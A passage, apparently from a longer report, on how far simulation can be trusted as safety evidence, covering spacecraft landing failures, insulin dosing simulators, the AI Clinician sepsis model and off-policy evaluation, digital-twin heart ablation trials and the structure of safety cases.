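Engineers missed this fault in testing partly because the real thruster controller was being used elsewhere for a test firing of the engines. They replaced it with an emulator, a program or device that imitates hardware, which did not reveal that a map was missing. The document defining how the controller should connect to the rest of the spacecraft also omitted the requirement for the second map, so testing the software against that document would not have exposed the fault.

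NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used only about 24 times since 2004. The review team listed 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. According to NASA, these include better end-to-end tests, with emulators similar enough to the real flight system to expose such problems. Before the next test flight, SciTechDaily reported that Boeing had adopted an integrated rehearsal of the mission before every flight.

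This addressed the software, but Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, had propulsion problems. The mission, planned for up to 14 days, lasted 93. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the testing that qualifies equipment for flight, and cultural problems. An end-to-end rehearsal can show that the software commands the right thruster at the right time, but the simulated thruster will work unless someone has modeled the fault.

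### HAKUTO-R Mission 2 and its rangefinder

ispace's second lander also crashed on the Moon, on 6 June 2025, but for a different reason. Its laser rangefinder was late in producing valid measurements, so the lander did not slow down enough. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system, and found no sign that anyone had installed the rangefinder at the wrong angle. It concluded that the instrument had probably either deteriorated during the flight or never performed as well as expected.

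If the rangefinder deteriorated, an accurate simulation of a healthy one would not have predicted the crash, although engineers could still have rehearsed losing its data. If it never performed as expected, a simulation based on its expected performance would have been wrong from the start. The published findings do not show which happened. The rangefinder was a new model for ispace because, according to jatan.space, the supplier had stopped making the one that flew on the first mission.

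The first lander disregarded readings from a working rangefinder. The second lander's rangefinder did not work, and a backup would have helped. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* points out that neither lander had a visual sensor to measure its distance from the surface.

An external task force later examined more than the rangefinder. Its seven recommendations, reported in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include navigation by comparing the terrain with a map, more resources for testing, better selection of suppliers and better ways of detecting and recovering from faults. Blaming the crash on the rangefinder alone would not explain why the company chose that instrument, how the company tested it or why the lander could not cope without it.

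ispace has since changed the engine of its next lander. This time the change came before the detailed design. sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the preliminary design review completed in November 2026 confirmed that the overall design works with the new engine. ispace now plans to launch in 2028.

### Four kinds of simulation error

The errors in these cases fall into four groups, and each calls for a different check.

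| Error | Example | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing physics | Schiaparelli's parachute | Compare the model with NASA's models and flight data |
| Wrong scenario | HAKUTO-R Mission 1's route | Repeat the landing simulations over the new terrain |
| Wrong component data | Schiaparelli's rotation sensor | Saturate the delivered sensor and time its warning flag |
| Incomplete integration | Starliner's clock and thruster map | Run the final software with realistic hardware across several phases |

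One accident can involve several kinds of error. Schiaparelli crashed because of both the violent swinging and the long warning flag, and correcting either would probably have saved it. Starliner's thruster map could also count as wrong component data, because the emulator did not behave enough like the real controller.

The failure of NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a small satellite lost the day after its launch in February 2025, fits two of the groups. *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) describes a sign error that turned the satellite's solar panels away from the Sun. When the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, tested the panel motors, a positive command turned them clockwise, as the specification required. But in the flight commands, positive meant anticlockwise. An end-to-end test of the panels with the final software should have caught the mismatch, but nobody ran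 one.

The satellite's threshold for detecting excessive voltage was also wrong. An engineer had worked out the correct value before launch, but it never reached the software. The resulting false alarms triggered unnecessary protective actions. The review board thought the satellite could have recovered from any one of its faults, given enough time, but not from all of them together.

Missing physics is the hardest of the four to check for, because engineers may not know what is missing. Tolker-Nielsen suggests a way to prepare for it without modelling it exactly. For the next Mars lander, the inquiry recommended simulating a simple oscillating force on the parachute line that varies in strength and direction, and making the software cope with the worst cases. As in robust control, the assumed disturbance has to be at least as large as the real one, but engineers don't need to predict how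 a canopy will flutter.

The other three errors would have been easier to find. ispace already had a landing simulator and could have run it with a map of the new route. Timing the flag on Schiaparelli's sensor would have required a turntable fast enough to saturate the sensor. Starliner's clock error would have appeared if the launch test had run a little longer.

### What investigators can see only afterwards

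These checks look obvious now because investigators have identified the faults. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that engineers had reproduced the failure in computer simulations by 23 November 2016, five weeks after the crash. By then they knew what wrong information to feed into the software. Before the flight, they would have had to pick this combination of faults from many. If a lander's design relied on 20 doubtful assumptions, and a crash required three particular ones to fail together, engineers would have 1,140 combinations to test.

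Some of the information needed to foresee these failures was available beforehand, though. Schiaparelli's engineers did not expect the parachute's behaviour, but NASA had published relevant experience in 2013. The rim of Atlas crater was on lunar maps. Schiaparelli's engineers could also have asked what would happen if the rotation sensor saturated, even without knowing why it might. The inquiry criticized them for doing too little of this "what if" analysis, a criticism that would have been fair even before the crash.

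Investigations also find faults that made no difference. Schiaparelli's software mishandled the direction of rotation when the sensor saturated, but later tests showed that the landing would have failed anyway. Spacecraft that land successfully may have similar or worse faults that nobody finds. The investigators thought that a successful landing would probably have left Schiaparelli's other weaknesses undiscovered, and ESA's director general made the same point in *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

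A mission's success is weak evidence that its simulations were sound. Engineers found the error in Starliner's thruster map because a fault in the spacecraft's clock had led them to search for others. If the clock had worked, they might not have rechecked the separation software, and a flight that seemed to be going perfectly could have ended in a collision.

### Why accident reports cannot measure the benefit

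Like warehouse injury records, crash inquiries leave out the accidents that simulation prevented. Suppose that 100 spacecraft designs each contain one fatal flaw. If simulation reveals 90 of the flaws and engineers correct them, ten spacecraft will crash, compared with 90 if it reveals only ten. In both cases, investigators will find that simulation missed the flaw behind every crash, so their findings can't show what share of flaws simulation catches.

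When a simulated lander crashes, an engineer corrects the software and reruns the simulation, and the fault may be recorded only in the project's internal log. Published accounts also come disproportionately from teams that are willing or obliged to explain their failures. ispace gave an unusually detailed briefing on its first crash, but another company could keep a similar failure largely private.

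For the same reason, the four kinds of error may not be equally common. Inquiries are more likely to identify errors that leave clear traces in the data sent back before a crash. ESA knows a lot about Schiaparelli's last minutes because the lander sent measurements to its mothership throughout the descent. Without those data, investigators might have blamed the parachute or the thrusters, both of which worked.

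Project logs would provide better evidence if they recorded when engineers found each serious fault and whether they did so through simulation, hardware tests, inspection or flight. Engineers could then calculate the share of known faults that simulation caught. The share of all faults would be lower, because the logs would omit those that nobody found.

A team could estimate the share of faults that simulation misses by planting faults in a copy of the software and asking another team to find them in simulation. Finding 18 out of 20 would be encouraging, but it would not mean that the testers would find 90 percent of real faults. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and nobody on Schiaparelli's team had thought to question the 15-millisecond figure.

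## Medical decisions tested on simulated patients and past records

Doctors can test a decision on simulated patients or against records of past treatment, but both methods rely on assumptions about treatments that those patients never received. Engineers can rerun a spacecraft's failed descent in a simulator with corrected software to see whether it would have landed, but doctors have no comparable way to learn whether a patient who died would have survived on a different dose. The evidence for testing decisions this way is strongest for automated insulin dosing and much weaker for sepsis. Randomised trials of digital twins of the heart have had promising results.

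### Why patients are harder to simulate than machines

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) argues for testing insulin systems in computer simulation. It cites as a precedent the Boeing 777, which engineers designed entirely on computers. But patients differ in ways that nobody specified, unlike 777s, which Boeing builds from drawings. Among the paper's 100 simulated adults, one unit of insulin covers from 4.6 to 21.1 grams of carbohydrate. A 60-gram meal would call for 13 units in one adult and fewer than 3 in another, so the first adult's dose could be dangerous for the second.

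Doctors also never observe the outcome of the treatment they did not give. A warehouse engineer can compare two choices by restacking the boxes and pulling a different one. A patient with a chronic condition can sometimes try two treatments in turn, although their body and habits may change in between. But a patient with sepsis can't go back to the first hour of the illness, and a surgeon can't restore heart tissue after burning it.

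A model can predict a treatment's average effect correctly and still be wrong about every patient, and this is hard to detect because no patient's case can be repeated with a different treatment. For example, if a drug helped half of all patients and harmed the other half equally, a model that predicted no effect for anyone would get the average exactly right. Randomised trials solve part of this problem. Because they assign treatments by chance, each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other group under the other treatment. This allows a reliable comparison between groups, but it doesn't show how a single patient would have responded to the other treatment.

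### The UVA/Padova simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that helps tissues take glucose from the blood. An automated insulin system, or artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts a pump. Insulin cannot be removed once it is delivered, and too much may cause hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose.

Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for testing these systems. Its core is a set of equations that track glucose in two compartments, which Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, set out as follows:

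$$\frac{dG_p}{dt}=EGP+R_a-U_{ii}-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt}=-U_{id}+k_1G_p-k_2G_t$$

$G_p$ is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and $G_t$ is the glucose in tissues that exchange it more slowly. The liver releases glucose at the rate $EGP$, and a meal adds it at the rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use glucose at a constant rate, $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys remove it at the rate $E$ when $G_p$ is high. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe the movement of glucose between the two compartments.

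Insulin acts by making the liver release less glucose and by raising $U_{id}$, the amount that the slower tissues use:

$$U_{id}=\frac{(V_{m0}+V_{mx}X)\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t},\qquad \frac{dX}{dt}=-pX+p\,(I-I_b)$$

Here $I$ is the insulin level in the blood, $I_b$ is its usual level, and $X$ is insulin's delayed effect. $V_{m0}$, $V_{mx}$, $K_{m0}$ and $p$ are constants for each patient. The delay makes overdoses hard to correct. If $p$ were 0.03 per minute, half of the effect would remain 23 minutes after the insulin level in the blood had returned to normal. Other equations describe digestion and the slow passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood.

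The original model has 26 adjustable parameters, and a virtual patient is one set of values for them. Kovatchev and colleagues created 300 such patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. They also simulated the errors of three glucose sensors, because a controller has no access to the true blood glucose. In data from 56 real sensors of one type, 2.3 percent of readings were off by more than 30 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), compared with 2.8 percent in the simulation.

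The simulator lets engineers rehearse faults too dangerous to test on a person. In one test, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump emptying its 300-unit insulin reservoir at full speed into patients whose glucose started at 110 mg/dl. The glucose of a patient unusually sensitive to insulin fell to 70 mg/dl, the bottom of the target range, in 37.5 minutes. A patient with very low sensitivity took more than two hours. An alarm after half an hour would therefore give the sensitive patient less than eight minutes before their glucose fell below the target range.

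Kovatchev and colleagues also compared two kinds of controller. One reacted to glucose readings and tended to give too much insulin after meals, which caused hypoglycaemia a few hours later. Researchers had already seen the same effect in real patients. The other used advance notice of meals to deliver insulin earlier and generally avoided the problem. The team acknowledges that the first controller might have done better with different settings, so the comparison does not establish which type is better.

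### From virtual patients to human trials

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin control systems. Three months later, it allowed a human trial of one such system based only on simulated tests. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large virtual population can represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals can. They also say that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, and they call simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials rather than a replacement.

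Dalla Man and colleagues explain that in 2008, the team had reliable data on how the model's parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes. To create virtual patients with diabetes, it kept that pattern of variation and shifted some of the averages, for example by assuming that these patients' livers release more glucose. It then made similar adjustments to create virtual adolescents and children.

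Even a perfectly representative group of 300 patients would miss most rare conditions. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous reaction to a controller, the chance that none of the 300 had it would be 74 percent. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of people with type 1 diabetes in 2025 at 9.5 million. At that rate, 9,500 of them would have the reaction.

Hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in later human trials of automated systems than it had been in the virtual patients, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). A system could therefore look safer in simulation than it was, as with the robot models that wrongly predicted success.

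One cause was missing physiology. When glucose falls below a certain level, insulin paradoxically becomes more effective, which pushes glucose down further. Dalla Man and colleagues added this in the 2013 version by replacing $X$ in the equation for $U_{id}$ with

$$X\,(1+r_1\cdot\text{risk})$$

The risk term is zero at or above the patient's usual glucose level. It grows as glucose falls to 60 mg/dl and stays constant below that, and $r_1$ sets the size of the effect. The new version also includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it is low. Its virtual patients have a usual glucose level of about 120 mg/dl rather than 140, so a smaller drop makes their glucose dangerously low.

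The developers compared the new version of the simulator with 24 real patients, who each ate a dinner and a breakfast twice, giving 96 glucose profiles. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that the simulator now reproduces the frequency of hypoglycaemia well. This is good evidence for those two meals, but 24 people are too few to test how the simulator handles unusual patients.

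The revision may even have made unusual virtual patients rarer. It rejects combinations of parameters beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average, in order to exclude physiologically implausible patients. Some real patients may have such combinations, and a controller designed for typical people may be most likely to harm them.

Dalla Man and colleagues also note that the FDA had accepted both versions only for a single meal. A real person's insulin sensitivity changes during the day, but the model's parameters did not, so the team considered simulations of several meals unrealistic. Yet the 2009 paper compared controllers over three days with three meals a day. A later version handles breakfast, lunch and dinner. *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system* restates that version's published equations and corrects two of them. Outsiders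 can correct the model because it consists of readable equations.

### Predicting the treatment a patient did not get

The hardest test of an insulin simulator is predicting how the same person would do on a different system. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024) tested this with data from a crossover trial, in which each participant used two automated systems in turn. One was a hybrid system, which normally relies on the user to announce meals, and the other was fully automatic.

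The researchers built a simulator from each participant's data on one system, replaced that system with the other, and compared the prediction with what had actually happened. They did this for 64 pairings of a participant and a system. The main measure was the percentage of time that glucose stayed in the target range:

| System | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 84.89% | 84.31% |
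| Fully automatic | 76.58% | 77.41% |
| Difference between systems | 8.31 points | 6.90 points |

Both predictions were within 1 percentage point of the result, and the simulator correctly ranked the hybrid system as better. Equivalence tests also ruled out clinically important differences between simulation and reality in time above the range and in two indices of how often and how far glucose strayed from normal.

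Time below the range failed the test because the data could not rule out an error large enough to matter, though the simulator may still have been accurate about hypoglycaemia. Because this measure is the closest to immediate harm, a good match in the overall average is not enough to show that a change of treatment is safe. Errors for individual participants could also have cancelled out in the averages.

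Automated insulin dosing is still the medical application best suited to rehearsal in simulation, because researchers understand much of the physiology, a sensor shows the result of each adjustment within minutes, and patients can safely try two systems in turn. Human trials also revealed the simulator's worst known error, which its developers then corrected.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intensive care doctors support the patient's circulation with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood, but too much can also do harm, and experts disagree about the best balance.

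The AI Clinician, introduced in 2018, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it learned from the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis, taken from a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Software divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states, which grouped patients with similar measurements. Reinforcement learning then selected a dose of each treatment for every state.

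The records serve as a simple world model, showing how often patients in one state moved to another after a particular dose and how many eventually survived. Unlike the insulin simulator, this model has no equations for the heart or blood vessels. It can predict the effect of a dose only if doctors gave that dose to similar patients.

Even records from thousands of patients may include few cases of each treatment in each state. If each patient contributed ten blocks and software sorted the treatments into 25 combinations (five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor), the 170,830 blocks would average about 228 per state, or nine for each combination in each state. If the true survival rate were 80 percent for every combination, all nine patients would survive 13 percent of the time. Among 25 equally good combinations, at least one would almost certainly have a perfect record by chance, and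 an algorithm looking for the best treatment would choose it, which is model exploitation with hospital records as the model. Designers can require a minimum number of cases before allowing a recommendation, but this also rules out treatments that doctors rarely try.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision rule, or policy, would have performed, using records of decisions made by someone else. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, which applies off-policy evaluation to another group of patients, defines the weight for a single decision as the ratio between the two policies. Over $T$ decisions, the ratios multiply:

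$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the probability that the new policy would choose treatment $a_t$ for a patient in state $s_t$, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, $\pi_1$ is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement between the policy and the doctor reduces the patient's weight to zero.

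Suppose doctors chose the recommended dose 30 percent of the time at each of ten steps. The proportion of patients who received the whole recommended treatment would be $0.3^{10}$, or about one in 169,000. The table shows how many matches to expect among 17,083 patients at different rates of agreement:

| Agreement at each step | Patients matching all ten steps | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 5,960 |
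| 70% | 2.8% | about 480 |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 17 |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.1 |

At 30 percent agreement, there is about a 90 percent chance that no patient matches, in which case the estimated survival rate is zero. If exactly one patient matches and survives, that patient's weight of 169,000 produces an estimate of about 990 percent. These estimates would average out to the correct rate over many sets of records, but researchers have only one. A common variation divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent. With a single match, however, the estimate is 100 percent if that patient lived and 0 if the patient died.

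The method works well when a new policy agrees with doctors' existing decisions 90 percent of the time, because little of the treatment changes. It is least reliable for policies that would change treatment most.

Researchers have partial remedies. They can soften the policy so that it sometimes chooses other doses, which lets more patients count, but they are then evaluating a different policy from the one they propose. They can also combine the records with a model, as *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* does with a "doubly robust" estimate. In its general form, the estimate at each step is

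$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(s)=\hat V(s)+\rho\,\bigl(r+\gamma\hat V_{\text{DR}}(s')-\hat Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The model predicts the value $\hat V(s)$ of following the new policy from the patient's current state. The bracket measures the difference between the model's prediction for the treatment actually given, $\hat Q(s,a)$, and what followed, which is the immediate result $r$ plus the estimated value of the next state $s'$, discounted by $\gamma$. The ratio $\rho$ is $\pi_1/\pi_0$ for that decision. This correction resembles the way Badithela and colleagues used a few real robot trials to correct simulated ones. But if the policy allows only one dose and the doctor gave a different one, $\rho$ is zero and the correction disappears. When few patients received the doses the policy would choose, the result is mostly the model's own estimate of the policy it produced.

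### Reasons that never reached the record

A larger database would provide more matching patients but would not remove hidden confounding. Doctors choose treatments partly based on things they see but do not write down, and those things may also affect survival. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* explains that records show what doctors chose to do, not what would have happened otherwise. The review adds that learning systems assume the records contain every relevant factor, "which is rarely true".

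In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the records put everyone in the same state, but half have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that the records omit. Doctors give a high dose of vasopressor to most of the patients with mottled skin and a low dose to most of the others.

| Skin | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: patients | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
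| Normal | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Total | 500 | 128 (26%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The high dose reduces deaths in both groups. But 26 percent of patients on the high dose died, compared with 16 percent on the low dose, so software without access to the skin column would recommend the low dose for everyone. Off-policy evaluation with the same records would predict a death rate of 16 percent if everyone received the low dose. The true rate would be 25 percent, compared with 19 percent if everyone received the high dose. Using a million such records would narrow the prediction's margin of error but would not correct the prediction.

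Defenders of these systems can reply that intensive-care records are unusually detailed and indirectly capture the important signs. Mottled skin, for example, often accompanies low blood pressure, which is recorded. This probably reduces the bias, but researchers can't tell from the records how much remains.

Another response is to check the recommendations for known dangers instead of estimating survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and checked the AI Clinician's recommendations for them. This check avoids the shortage of matching patients and most of the confounding, because doctors already know why the recommendation would be dangerous. It can't show that the remaining recommendations are better than ordinary care, or detect a hazard that nobody listed.

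A prospective trial could answer the main question, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the AI Clinician's advice to treat patients. Only three of the 50 healthcare studies in the review described earlier had reached a prospective human trial. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that doctors should treat most such recommendations as hypotheses. I agree, and would give little weight to an estimated survival gain based only on off-policy evaluation.

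### Rehearsing ablation on a digital heart

Ablation treats an irregular heartbeat (arrhythmia) by destroying the tissue that sustains it, usually with heat from a catheter. If the surgeon destroys too little, the arrhythmia may return and the patient may need another procedure. Destroying too much permanently damages the heart, and the scars can create new paths for an arrhythmia. A simulation that finds the smallest effective target could prevent irreversible harm.

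In April 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a trial of this approach for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers that can cause sudden death. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* explains that the team built a twin of each patient's heart from an MRI scan, including scars from earlier heart attacks. They then rehearsed the treatment:

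1. They sent simulated electrical waves through the twin to find where a wave became trapped around damaged tissue.
2. They destroyed that tissue in the simulation and stimulated the heart again.
3. If another arrhythmia appeared, they added a target and repeated the test.
4. They transferred the targets to the system that guides the real catheter.

According to the trial's report, quoted in *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026), the FDA limited the trial to ten participants at one institution. At the end of every procedure, doctors could no longer provoke the arrhythmia, and no complications occurred around the time of the procedure. AP's *To fix a patient's irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital 'twin'* reports that eight patients had no arrhythmia more than a year later, while two had a single brief episode as they healed. Eight of the ten had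 stopped taking drugs for arrhythmia.

The trial had no comparison group. The researchers cite a typical long-term success rate of 60 percent for conventional ablation, and Johns Hopkins describes its own result as 100 percent. If the true rate were 60 percent, ten successes in ten would happen only 0.6 percent of the time. But if the two brief episodes counted as failures, the result would be eight in ten, and eight or more successes would happen 17 percent of the time. The apparent advantage therefore depends partly on how those episodes are counted and on whether the ten patients resembled those behind the 60 percent figure. The trial does show that doctors can carry out a plan rehearsed on a twin, and its results justify a larger study.

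An earlier study compared the twins' predictions with measurements taken inside the heart. The twins identified 21 of 26 zones where electrical signals slowed, which can help sustain an arrhythmia (Waight, *Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in VT*, 2025). The study covered 18 patients at one centre, 17 of them men (American College of Cardiology, *Digital Twins Accurately Detect Substrate Abnormalities in VT Ablation*, 2025). If a surgeon relied on the twins alone, the five missed zones could go untreated. A falsely identified zone would be worse in one respect, because the surgeon might burn tissue that should have been left alone.

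### Randomised trials of heart twins

Larger trials have compared simulation-guided ablation with conventional ablation in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. *Digital Twin Models in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review, describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 87 patients to conventional ablation or to a plan chosen by simulation. For each patient in the simulation group, they tried five patterns of ablation on a model and used the one that stopped the arrhythmia with the least damage. After a year, the arrhythmia had returned in 14 percent of the simulation group and 41 percent of the conventional group.

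A trial called CUVIA-PRR followed, with 304 patients at four South Korean centres. Everyone received the standard treatment, which isolates the veins that bring blood from the lungs. For half of the patients, researchers also searched a digital twin for spots that seemed to sustain the arrhythmia, and doctors destroyed any they found. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports that after 18 months, 77.9 percent of the twin group were free of arrhythmia, compared with 59.5 percent of the others. The groups had similar complication rates and procedure times (142 and 137 minutes).

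This is the strongest evidence here that rehearsing a medical procedure on a patient's twin improves the outcome, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Simulations on the twins identified suitable targets in only 43.2 percent of the patients in the twin group. The rest received the same treatment as the comparison group, so any benefit from the extra ablation had to come from that 43.2 percent. To produce an overall gain of 18.4 percentage points, it would have had to raise their success rate by about 43 points. That is a remarkably large effect, and chance may account for some of it. The data are compatible with a reduction in the recurrence rate of anywhere from 18 to 67 percent. The European Society of Cardiology's *Digital twin technology helps reduce the recurrence of atrial arrhythmias* (2025) discloses that Hui-Nam Pak is the inventor on a patent application for the system that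 created the twins.

Another randomised trial shows how loosely people use the term "digital twin". InEurHeart, published in February 2026, assigned 113 patients with ventricular tachycardia at 14 European centres to conventional ablation or to ablation guided by a CT scan. IHU Liryc (2026), a heart institute in Bordeaux whose spin-off company developed the technology, calls the three-dimensional model made from the scan a digital twin. The institute says the model locates scars, but does not mention using it to simulate electrical waves or try out an ablation. On that description, doctors used the model to find scars, not to rehearse the procedure.

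The map shortened the average procedure from 149 to 120 minutes. The trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*, lists duration as the primary outcome. After a year, 77 percent of the CT group were free of recurrence, compared with 67 percent of the conventional group. With fewer than 60 patients in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in four if the methods were equally effective.

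### Simulators learned from hospital records

A heart twin applies known equations for the heart's electrical activity to a scan of one patient. For illnesses without such equations, researchers are training world models on the records of many patients. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, from November 2026, stands out because it compares a difficult prediction with the actual outcome.

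Many hospital simulators classify patients only by their current state, such as the level of life support they need. But a patient who has just improved to that level may have different prospects from one who has worsened to it. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) presents a model that also uses each patient's earlier course. For two groups that reached the same level of support by different routes, the model predicted that recovery rates within 24 hours would differ by 6.4 percentage points. The observed difference was 6.7 points. Simpler models based on the current state missed the difference completely. The AI Clinician may lose similar information when it assigns patients to its 750 states, because those states omit any history that the measurements do not reflect.

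The researchers built the model to predict demand for beds and care, not to choose drugs. Its success shows that it can forecast how patients fare under their usual care. Predicting what would happen if doctors changed that care is harder. *EHRWorld* (2026) attempts this by simulating a patient's response to a series of treatments, and describes its approach as "fully causal".

Giving a model the treatment as an input does not by itself make its predictions causal. A model that learned from the vasopressor records in the earlier example could accurately forecast that 26 percent of patients on the high dose would die, and still give bad advice. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, makes this distinction, but also explains how a rollout can estimate the effect of a treatment. The method corresponds to a formula by the statistician James Robins, which in simplified form is

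$$P(Y=y\text{ under plan }a)=\sum_{l}P(y\mid l,a)\prod_{k}P(l_k\mid l_{<k},a_{<k})$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $a$ is the planned series of treatments, and $l_k$ is the patient's condition at step $k$. The symbols $l_{<k}$ and $a_{<k}$ mean the earlier conditions and treatments. A world model produces each new condition from those before it, and averaging over many rollouts approximates the sum.

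The formula gives the effect of the plan only if the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if some similar patients received the treatments in the plan. Learned patient simulators therefore face the same two objections as the AI Clinician, hidden confounding and a lack of matching patients, however realistic their simulated patients look. According to the review, the evidence for medical world models still comes mostly from past records or simulation.

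### Advice and automatic action

An insulin pump adjusts doses while its user is asleep, so there may be no one to question a bad decision. The AI Clinician only suggests a dose, and a doctor decides what to prescribe. The doctor may notice mottled skin that is missing from the record, which is an advantage over the software, especially when hidden confounding has distorted the recommendation.

The protection works only if the doctor can tell which recommendations to reject. Experts selected half of the 24 patient scenarios in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* to include cases where the AI Clinician's doses were similar to those of the patient's own doctors and cases where one or both differed. An unfamiliar dose is the hardest for a doctor to judge, because it could be a mistake or the improvement that the software was meant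 to find. If doctors rejected every such dose, they would avoid the danger but have no reason to use the system.

A trial in which software advises doctors tests the two together. If the doctors reject the most dangerous recommendations, patients may do well even though the software would harm them if it acted alone, so a good result would not justify connecting the software directly to a drug pump. In the heart trials, the software's role fell between advising doctors and acting alone. At Johns Hopkins, doctors performed the ablation themselves but aimed only at the twin's targets instead of searching for their own, which removed one independent check on the twin.

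As another check, they tried to provoke the arrhythmia again before ending the procedure. If the twin had missed a target, they could have found out while the patient was still on the table and treated more tissue. They could not have learned from this test whether they had already burned too much. An insulin system can likewise stop its pump when glucose falls, but the insulin already under the skin continues to act, and the patient may have to eat sugar to counter it. A sleeping patient has to wake up first, so an automatic system needs to raise the alarm well before glucose becomes dangerously low.

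## How a safety case uses simulation as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough to use, written so that other people can check it. A successful simulated run isn't enough on its own, so the safety case also has to include the engineers' explanation of why the real machine should behave like the simulated one, and what protects people if it doesn't.

### The parts of a safety case

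Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that a safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. For a robot that has to stop before it reaches a person, the parts might be:

- **Claim:** a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot always stops in time".
- **Evidence:** facts that people can trust, such as the results of 100 braking tests.
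- **Argument:** the reasoning that connects the two, for example that the tests used the heaviest load and the most slippery floor.
- **Assumption:** something the argument takes for granted, such as that nobody runs towards the robot.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small drone. The claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight, and the defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". Engineers can answer a defeater by showing that it is false, changing the machine or narrowing the claim. For the drone, they might calibrate the monitor before every flight.

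Some defeaters concern the reasoning rather than the machine. In another of Gohar and colleagues' examples, someone concludes from two one-minute flights that a battery will last eight minutes. The measurements may be accurate, but they don't cover the conditions in the claim. Engineers make the same mistake if they test a simulator with light boxes and then use it to judge heavy ones.

### Why a simulator needs its own argument

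A result such as 50,000 simulated crates staying upright is evidence about real crates only if a second argument shows that the simulator predicts toppling accurately. This argument has to cover the specific outcome being predicted, because a simulator can be accurate about one outcome and poor at another. Amazon's best traffic model, for example, predicts congestion well but misplaces robots by several metres.

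NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) builds this into its definition of validation, which measures accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". Under the standard, developers write down the model's intended use at the start and, after testing, state the permissible uses that the results support. Anyone who later wants to run the model has to compare their proposed use with the permissible ones. That comparison is meant to catch changes like the one to HAKUTO-R's landing site.

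Even when a simulator looks realistic, a safety case still has to argue that its results can be trusted. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends checking how a simulator models physics, sensors, contact, delays, human behaviour and failures against physical results.

### NASA's levels of evidence

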